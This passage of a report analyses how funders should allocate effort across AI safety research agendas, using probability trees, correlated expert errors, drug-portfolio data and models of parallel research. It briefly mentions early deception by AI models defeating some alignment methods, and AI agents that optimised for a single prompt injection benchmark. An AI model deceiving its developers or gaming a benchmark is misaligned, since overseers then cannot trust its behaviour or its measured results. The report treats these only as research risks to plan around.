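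The preference for variety had little effect. After the reviewers met in person, they changed the ranking of the projects and substantially lowered their estimates, most of which fell below the range in which the preference mattered. The model recommended six projects, two each using RNA, viral vectors and proteins, but it had only a 54% chance of ranking this portfolio above the runner-up. CEPI's board approved four of the six after further checks.

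### A tree for six agendas

The same kind of tree works for AI safety. All the probabilities in this example are invented:

- Every agenda needs developers to have enough time to apply a working technique before they deploy a dangerous system (probability 0.6).
- RLHF, RLAIF and debate also need checking a piece of work to be easier than doing it (0.7).
- Representation engineering, reverse engineering and causal abstractions (which match parts of a network to steps in a simpler explanation) also need researchers to be able to find human concepts inside a model (0.7).
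- If its assumptions hold, each agenda works with probability 0.5, independently of the others.

Each agenda therefore works with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. The any-success probability takes three steps:

1. If developers have enough time, at least one agenda in a given family works with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.6125.
2. At least one agenda in either family then works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.6125)² = 0.85.
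3. Including the chance that developers have enough time, P_any = 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51.

If six agendas each had a 0.79 chance of failing and were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.79^6 = 0.76. With a 0.49 probability that all six fail, they are equivalent to ln(0.49)/ln(0.79) = 3.0 independent agendas.

The next table changes one probability at a time.

| Probability changed | P_any if halved | P_any if raised to 1 |
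|---|---|---|
| Developers have enough time (0.6) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| One family's assumption (0.7) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| One agenda's own chance (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The common assumption has the largest effect on P_any, because it caps P_any at 0.6. Adding a third family of three similar agendas would raise P_any only from 0.51 to 0.57. Adding one agenda that doesn't need the common assumption would raise it to 0.58, even if that agenda had only a 15% chance of working.

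The effective number hides much of this:

| Probability that developers have enough time | Each agenda's chance | P_any | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 4.4 |

From the first row to the third, P_any triples but the effective number rises by only about 40%, because each agenda's own chance rises too.

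Before using the tree, the analyst should show the experts the conditional probabilities it implies. If debate works, RLHF's chance of working rises from 21% to 50%, and reverse engineering's rises to 35%. If five of the agendas have failed, the sixth has a 4% chance. An expert who finds one of these figures absurd should change the tree. Experts find it easier to check conditional probabilities than to produce them unaided.

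A tree cannot represent every common cause. In Dung and Mai's analysis, early deception threatens RLHF, RLAIF and representation engineering but not debate, so it affects some agendas in both families but not all of them. If it has a 0.2 chance of happening and would defeat those three agendas, P_any falls only from 0.51 to 0.49, because the other three can still succeed. Such a cause can matter much less than one that defeats every agenda.

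### Experts who share their errors

Asking more experts about the tree may add less information than it seems to, because AI safety researchers often share teachers and reading. With an error correlation of 0.25, ten experts would count as about three independent ones under the averaging formula.

Errors in other fields can be more correlated than that. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's estimate was too high or too low when panels answered questions with known answers. For eight experts on how pollutants spread through the air, the average correlation was 0.55, equivalent to 1.6 independent experts. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of 23 questions, but would be expected to do so on fewer than one if their errors were independent. For five property investment managers who forecast office rents, the correlation was 0.32,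 equivalent to 2.2 independent experts.

Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in only about half of the panels they could test, which they thought was less than many people would have expected. The rejections mostly came from panels with many test questions, so the other panels may have had too few questions to reveal dependence.

Correcting for shared errors is also harder than detecting them. Kallen and Cooke tried a formula that combines experts' answers while allowing for their average correlation. They scored how well the combined estimates fitted the true answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.0001 for the pollution panel, compared with 0.15 for an equally weighted average. For the property managers, the scores were 0.02 and 0.12. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on the test questions scored 0.33 or more in both cases.

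Shared errors do the most damage when they concern the common assumption. If every expert overestimates by 0.2 the chance that developers will have enough time, P_any is too high by 0.17, and averaging more answers does not correct this. An analyst should therefore look outside AI safety for experts on that assumption, such as people who have studied how companies behave in a race to market.

### Checking the answers

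Weighting experts by past performance requires questions whose answers eventually become known. It may take decades to learn whether an agenda makes highly capable AI safe, or people may learn that it failed only through a disaster. Even then, each agenda would provide only one outcome, and all six together would provide only one test of the assumption they share.

Experiments with planted failures could provide substitute questions. Before the results are known, an analyst could ask experts, "If RLHF fails to remove this flaw, how likely is debate to remove it?" and later score hundreds of answers. The questions should be about dependence, because experts who are good at judging single quantities may not be good at judging how they are related. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that participants who were good at expressing their uncertainty were not necessarily good at estimating dependence.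 A bad score on planted failures would be a reason to give an expert less weight, though a good score would not prove that the expert can judge future systems.

Surveys of safety researchers could collect the probabilities for a tree, but only with the right questions. Ratings of how promising each agenda is cannot reveal dependence, however many researchers answer. If a thousand people each give two agendas a 20% chance, P_any for the pair could be anything from 20% to 40%. A useful survey would ask for:

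- the probability of each shared assumption
- each agenda's chance of success if its assumptions are true, and if they are false
- a few conditional probabilities for pairs of agendas, to test the tree
- the probability that something not on the list defeats every agenda.

Researchers should answer separately before they discuss the questions. CEPI's reviewers revised their estimates a great deal after meeting. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, but it could also have spread one person's error to the others.

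The last item on the list matters because a tree gives any cause it omits a probability of zero. If an unlisted cause has a 0.2 chance of making all six agendas fail, P_any falls from 0.51 to 0.41, a larger drop than if one family's assumption became half as likely. Experts can look for such causes by imagining that every agenda has failed and explaining why. Some causes will still be missing, so the tree should include a branch for them, though its probability can only be a guess.

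## Using the estimate to allocate research effort

A tree of shared assumptions gives a funder probabilities, but the funder still has to decide where the next grant should go. Investors make similar decisions about shares whose prices move together, and research funders have borrowed the word "portfolio" from them. However, portfolio theory needs data that AI safety doesn't have. Uncited calculations in this section are original to this report, and the probabilities in its examples are invented.

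### What an investor needs to know

Harry Markowitz introduced portfolio theory in 1952. Kumar, Lo and colleagues, in *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, summarise its first principle as the idea that combining risky assets reduces overall risk unless the assets are perfectly correlated. Risk here means the variance of the portfolio's return. For ten projects, that variance is a weighted sum of 10 variances, one per project, and 45 covariances, one per pair. Because there are many more pairs than projects, most of the risk usually comes from the covariances.

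Portfolio theory requires observed returns, covariances estimated from them, holdings that can be any size, and an investor who dislikes variance. All four requirements are hard to meet in alignment research.

A research agenda has at most one outcome, which people may learn only when they deploy a highly capable system, whereas a share has a new price every day.

Nobody can calculate covariances without a series of outcomes. The 57 alternatives on the adjusted Shallow Review list form 1,596 pairs. Experts could guess a covariance for each pair, but a program that searches for the lowest variance would then favour the pairs whose dependence the experts had most underestimated.

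Research teams mostly can't be divided as finely as money. An investor can move 3% of a fund between companies in seconds, whereas some alignment agendas have only about three researchers. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists between methods and therefore stresses well-planned training.

The last requirement fails because variance is the wrong thing to avoid when one success is enough. In the earlier example of ten approaches with a correlation of 0.25, the expected number of successes is 2 and its variance is 5.2, whether the correlation comes from a shared assumption or a shared breakthrough, so Markowitz's investor would be indifferent between the two cases. But the probability of at least one success, P_any, is 0.50 with the shared assumption and 0.81 with the shared breakthrough.

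### Drug projects that fail together

Drug development is a better fit, because regulators eventually approve a drug or they don't. Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, simulated a fund that raises $575 million from bonds and shares, buys 23 early-stage projects for rare diseases and sells the survivors, ideally after their phase 2 trials. Earlier simulations had treated the projects as independent. Lo and Siah varied the correlation between them:

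| Correlation between projects | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' expected annual return | 11.9% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment, divided by its standard deviation) | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Chance that shareholders lose money | 10.9% | 19.3% | 24.4% |
| Chance of more than 25% a year | 6.7% | 14.5% | 20.2% |

Correlation makes both very bad and very good results more likely. For shareholders, occasional huge gains partly offset the extra losses. The offset is much smaller for a funder who needs just one working technique, because a fifth or sixth success is worth little.

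Even here, the correlation was a guess. Lo and Siah searched the literature, found no historical estimates, and used 0.20 as their main assumption.

Conter and Ion, in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, looked for evidence of the dependence in drug records. They grouped drugs by the biological target each is meant to act on, such as a particular receptor. Their data contain 47,546 drugs but only 3,464 targets, an average of 13.7 drugs per target. A target works much like a shared assumption. Sixteen drugs that block one growth-factor receptor failed in all 183 of their trials, which suggests that the idea behind the target was wrong. At least nine antibodies aimed at another target won approval after early trials showed that the idea was right. Across the whole sample, a drug's chance of approval was 0.94 percentage points higher for each percentage point increase in the approval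 rate of the other drugs with the same target.

Conter and Ion then simulated portfolios of 20 drugs in two ways, by choosing drugs at random and by choosing a target at random and taking every drug aimed at it. For drugs that started development in 2013, choosing drugs at random produced 1.01 approvals per billion dollars (standard deviation 0.41), and choosing by target produced 0.87 (standard deviation 0.46). Choosing by target gave more variable results in all 16 years they simulated. They think choosing by target is also closer to what companies do, because each target requires specialised expertise. The same is probably true of AI safety laboratories.

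Crowding around popular targets doesn't necessarily make the whole field less diverse. The number of drugs per target in new phase 1 trials nearly doubled between 1998 and 2023, but the number of targets also grew. Conter and Ion conclude that the average correlation between drugs fell.

### The eleventh approach

Nobody can repeat Conter and Ion's analysis for alignment, but one argument for diversity needs no record of returns. Take the earlier example of ten approaches that share an essential assumption, where each has a 0.2 chance of working (0.5 × 0.4) and P_any is 0.497. A funder can afford one more:

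- An eleventh approach of the same kind helps only if the assumption is true, the other ten fail and the eleventh works. It adds 0.5 × 0.6^10 × 0.4, or about 0.001.
- An outside approach that doesn't need the assumption, and has only a 0.1 chance of working, helps whenever the other ten fail. It adds 0.503 × 0.1, or about 0.05.

The outside approach is half as likely to work as an eleventh conventional approach but adds about 40 times as much, so the funder can be badly wrong about the probabilities and still be right to choose it. It would still add slightly more if its chance of working were only 1 in 400. If its chance stays at 0.1, the funder would have to be more than 98% sure of the shared assumption before the eleventh conventional approach became the better choice.

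Being wrong about the source of the dependence is more serious. The next table gives the same comparison for the three sources considered earlier, all with a correlation of 0.25.

| Source of the dependence | P_any for the ten | Added by an eleventh of the same kind | Added by an outside approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Shared difficulty | 0.64 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
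| Shared breakthrough | 0.81 | 0.028 | 0.019 |

With a shared breakthrough, the funder should choose the eleventh conventional approach, which still has a 0.15 chance after ten failures. The outside approach also has less of an advantage if the assumption is helpful rather than essential. In the earlier version where each approach has a 0.02 chance of working without the assumption, the eleventh conventional approach adds 0.010 and the outside approach adds 0.041.

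If all approaches cost the same, the funder should support several conventional ones before diversifying. When there is only one conventional approach, a second adds 0.12 and the outside approach adds 0.08. The funder should support three conventional approaches before the first outside one if the assumption has a 0.5 chance of being true, five if it has a 0.8 chance, and eight if it has a 0.95 chance.

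### Backing the best bet

The obvious objection is that funders should just back whatever has the highest expected value. It came up in a discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing as much good as possible with money and careers.

The post describes a hypothetical share that, each year, has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. Putting everything into it maximises expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after 100 years is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. Investors should therefore give up some expected return for bets that don't fail together, and the post recommends that charitable funders do the same.

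A commenter replied that this reasoning applies only to reinvested money. Most charitable projects benefit other people directly and don't produce funds for the next bet, so funders should want the bets with the highest expected value. Another commenter answered that people and reputation compound, since good researchers attract more good researchers. That may be a reason to protect the field from scandal or the loss of its main funder, but it doesn't show that research agendas should be uncorrelated.

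The objection succeeds against the argument from compounding, but a funder shouldn't necessarily back the most promising agenda, because the expected value of a grant depends on which other approaches exist. If every success were equally valuable, the eleventh conventional approach would be better because it adds 0.2 to the expected number of successes, while the outside approach adds 0.1. But if one success is enough, the outside approach has the higher expected value (0.050 compared with 0.001), so even a funder who doesn't mind risk should diversify.

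Investors raised the same objection with Neil Kumar when he was seeking money for BridgeBio, a company that develops many drugs for genetic diseases. They asked why he didn't choose the most promising drug and build a company around it. Kumar replied that a portfolio lowers risk and therefore the cost of raising capital. Kumar and colleagues, who include BridgeBio's founders, have an interest in that answer. It also depends on investors disliking risk, while the argument from the eleventh approach does not.

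The discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets* produced two further reasons to fund something other than the current favourite. An unfunded group may close before anyone discovers it was the better choice, and its closure may discourage others from starting something similar. Both reasons apply to small research teams.

A member of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, said its climate fund deliberately looked for investments that would matter most if others failed, such as carbon removal alongside faster decarbonisation. The post's author asked what belief all the fund's investments shared, and noticed that they all aimed to stop climate change rather than help people live with it. A funder of AI safety can test a list of grants by asking the same question.

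MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, has described its agendas as a diverse portfolio that might succeed in different worlds. A critic argued that if AI companies automate alignment research, the automated work will overtake most of what people are doing now. If the critic is right, a funder should judge human-led agendas by their chance of success in the worlds where automation fails. An agenda with a 20% chance overall but only a 2% chance in those worlds would then add less than one with a 10% chance whether or not automation works. MATS also replied that its agendas can support one another, for example when interpretability leads to better auditing. To the extent that they do, a funder should count them as parts of one solution rather than as alternatives.

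### Prototypes in parallel

The economist Richard Nelson made a classic case for parallel research in 1961. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests reveal a good design with probability 0.4, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

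With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, it falls to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the chance that both designs are poor is only 0.36. A third prototype costs more than it saves, but three is the best number if each month of delay costs $1 million.

Nelson's calculation assumes that the prototypes succeed or fail independently. With a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are poor is 0.36 + 0.24ρ, and the expected cost of building two is $70 million plus $50 million times that chance. The saving disappears once ρ exceeds 0.17. But a second prototype would still save time, and if each month saved is worth $1 million, it would be worth building as long as the correlation is below about 0.48.

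Scherer's main criticism is that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the air force builds a second only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor, the expected cost drops to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. The better strategy therefore depends on how much delay matters. A funder who expects dangerous systems soon should favour parallel research, because there may be no time for a second attempt.

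An earlier version of the analysis, Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommended parallel development when three conditions hold: the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment research meets the first two conditions and may meet the third, since a small team costs far less than training and deploying a leading model. But it lacks a prototype test that reliably separates good designs from poor ones. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* warns that parallel development isn't always appropriate and that it requires planners to assess technological risk accurately.

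The atomic bomb programme shows how unstable early rankings can be. The United States initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of their perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later. A funder who backed only the 1941 favourites would have taken a large risk, even though the ranking was reasonable at the time.

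### Dividing a research community

Nelson's air force decides how many designs to pay for. Kitcher (1990) asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* how a community should divide its scientists between a better method and a worse one. He imagined that one experiment in 1787 raised the probability of a new chemical theory from 49% to 51%, and that every rational chemist immediately abandoned the old theory. Each would have chosen sensibly, but the community would have divided its effort badly, because nobody would be left to explore a theory nearly as likely to be true.

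In his model, a method that receives n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k is how quickly it responds to effort. Each extra worker adds less than the one before. With N workers in total, the number who should use the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here p₁ refers to the better method and p₂ to the worse. Suppose p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3, k = 0.1 and N = 20. The formula gives 13.5 people for the better method, so six or seven should use the one that everyone agrees is worse. The chance of success is then 0.59, compared with 0.52 if all twenty use the better method. In a community of only six, everyone should use the better method.

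Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods never both succeed, and he notes that similar conclusions hold without that assumption. The size of the benefit depends heavily on it, though. If the methods are independent, the best division of the workforce is sixteen and four, which raises the chance of success only from 0.52 to 0.53. Dividing the workforce helps most when one method tends to work where the other fails, so it is again important to know what each method assumes.

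His second model covers a strong objection to diversity, that some agendas need a critical mass of researchers. In this model, progress is slow until enough people have joined, then fast, then slow again. Suppose a method needs all twenty workers to reach its full potential. The chance of success is 0.60 if they all use the better method, but 0.45 if they are divided evenly between the two methods. If ten people are enough, dividing the twenty evenly raises the chance to 0.90. A funder would therefore do better to fund fewer agendas adequately, choosing ones with different assumptions, than to give ten agendas a tenth of what each needs.

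Researchers who choose their own projects won't necessarily divide themselves well. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many possible strategies for solving a scientific problem are public knowledge, so competing teams often choose from the same list. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that some duplication is justified under uncertainty because it raises the chance of success, but competition can produce too much of it. Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed influential models of how scientists might divide their labour well. Strevens's explanation is the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first. In a critique described on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and a co-author argue that small changes to two assumptions make these models behave quite differently. A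 funder therefore shouldn't count on the pursuit of credit to divide researchers well.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This matters because P_any is the chance that a working technique exists, not the chance that developers choose it. If two techniques appear to work but only one does, a developer who picks one at random is wrong half the time. Using both would help if they are compatible. Otherwise, part of the budget for new agendas might be better spent on ways to tell good techniques from bad ones.

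### Neglected ideas and expensive techniques

AE Studio, the company behind the neglected-approaches agenda, argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the space of plausible alignment ideas, so even ideas that will probably fail are worth trying. But other researchers may have neglected these ideas because they are bad.

Neglect is some evidence against an idea, but it would have to be very strong evidence to make an eleventh conventional approach the better choice. Suppose half of all outside ideas have a 0.1 chance of working and the other half have none, and that researchers pass over 60% of the good ideas and 90% of the hopeless ones. A neglected idea is then good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.45), or 0.4, so its chance of working is 0.04. It still adds 0.02 to P_any, far more than the eleventh conventional approach. The eleventh would be better only if researchers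 passed over no more than about 2% of the good ideas.

History provides examples of both kinds of neglect. Kitcher describes how apparently rigorous calculations in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to rule out Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, while a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it and turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley defended the old chemistry just as stubbornly, but he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both communities benefited from their minorities, which used few resources.

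When a funder chooses from many neglected ideas, the most attractive one may look good only because nobody has criticised it yet. Before paying for a full project, the funder should ask several people who know the idea why they aren't working on it. Answers like "it has no benchmark" or "nobody would hire me" are weak evidence about whether the idea would work, but "we tried it and the signal disappeared in larger models" is strong evidence.

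A technique that works can still add little because developers won't pay to use it. Dung and Mai have this worry about Scientist AI and iterated amplification. If an outside approach has a 0.1 chance of working and developers would adopt it with probability 0.2, its effective chance is 0.02 and it adds 0.01 to P_any. That is still about eight times as much as the eleventh conventional approach adds, assuming developers would certainly adopt that approach.

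But expensive techniques all depend on developers paying for them. If there is a 0.2 chance that developers will pay, either for all of them or for none, then no number of expensive outside approaches can add more than 0.2 × 0.503, or about 0.10. After funding a few, a funder would do better to make one cheaper or to support rules that require developers to bear the cost.

### Substitutes for returns

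Funders have to decide whether to renew a grant before they know whether the research agenda will succeed. Several kinds of evidence are available earlier, but each can be misleading.

**Milestones stated in advance.** A team studying AI debate might predict that, within a year, non-experts will answer questions they can't check themselves more accurately with the help of a debate than with advice from a single AI. Writing the prediction down first prevents the team from redefining success later. Drug researchers similarly specify a trial's outcomes before it begins. In Conter and Ion's data, 8.3% of drugs in preclinical testing win approval, compared with 20.8% of those that enter phase 1, 29% of those that enter phase 2 and 63% of those that enter phase 3.

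Drug companies know how much passing each stage raises a drug's chance of success because they have records of more than 100,000 earlier programmes. Nobody has such records for alignment, and a team that wants its grant renewed has a reason to choose easy milestones. Suppose an agenda has a 0.2 chance of working, and that 90% of agendas that will work reach their milestone, but so do 60% of those that won't. Reaching the milestone raises the chance only to 0.27, whereas missing it lowers the chance to 0.06. Missing an easy milestone is therefore more informative than reaching it. Teams may also aim at the measure itself, like the AI agents that optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark.

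One test of an essential assumption can be informative about many agendas. Suppose a funder can afford ten projects. The conventional approaches share the assumption described earlier, and the outside approaches each have an independent 0.1 chance of success.

- Without a test, the best mix is three conventional approaches and seven outside ones, with a P_any of 0.71.
- If the funder instead spends a tenth of the budget on a test that always gives the right answer, the remaining nine projects can all be conventional if the assumption is true and all outside approaches if it is false. P_any is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.80.
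- If the test is right only 80% of the time, P_any is 0.72, so the test barely pays for itself.

Real tests may well be closer to the last case. An experiment can show that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood in debates between current models, but the advantage may disappear when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. A negative result can also mislead if the researchers tested a poor version of the method.

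A list of past agendas, with the reason each one ended, could show how often agendas fail and whether they fail together. The reasons matter because people stop projects for many causes unrelated to quality. In Conter and Ion's data on terminated drug trials with a recorded outcome, 8% ended for lack of efficacy, 5% for safety problems, 18% for poor enrolment and 4% for lack of funding. The reason is unknown for 32%. Terminations for lack of funding were more common when stock markets were weak. If a large AI safety funder withdrew, several agendas would end in the same year, and an analyst who had only the dates might mistake this for a shared technical failure.

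The record should therefore include what the team tried, what it observed and what would have made it continue. The best time to ask for this is soon after a project ends, since researchers who have moved on have little reason to publish their failures.

### When to shift effort

A refuted assumption is the clearest reason to move money, and the funder should then review every agenda that depends on it, including those meeting their own milestones. If the evidence only lowers the assumption's probability, the funder can recalculate how many of these agendas to support. In the earlier example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the funder should support three of them before the first outside approach, instead of five.

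A missed milestone affects one agenda, so continuing that agenda should be compared with the next-best use of the same team. Because retraining takes time, the alternative needs to be clearly better, not just slightly ahead in this year's ranking. Kitcher's example of the chemists and the bomb programme's changes in its preferred approach are both reasons not to move everyone at once.

Scherer's work on scheduling suggests keeping some money back. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. This works only if the sponsor can recognise success and has time for all six periods. It also assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If all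 60 depended on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 50% chance of being true, no schedule could raise the chance of success above 50%, and the money held back should go to projects that don't depend on that assumption.

When a funder stops funding most work on an agenda, keeping one or two people on it is often worth the cost. They can preserve the code and unpublished results, and notice if a new discovery makes the idea promising again. A funder who closes the last team working from a particular assumption may need years to train another.
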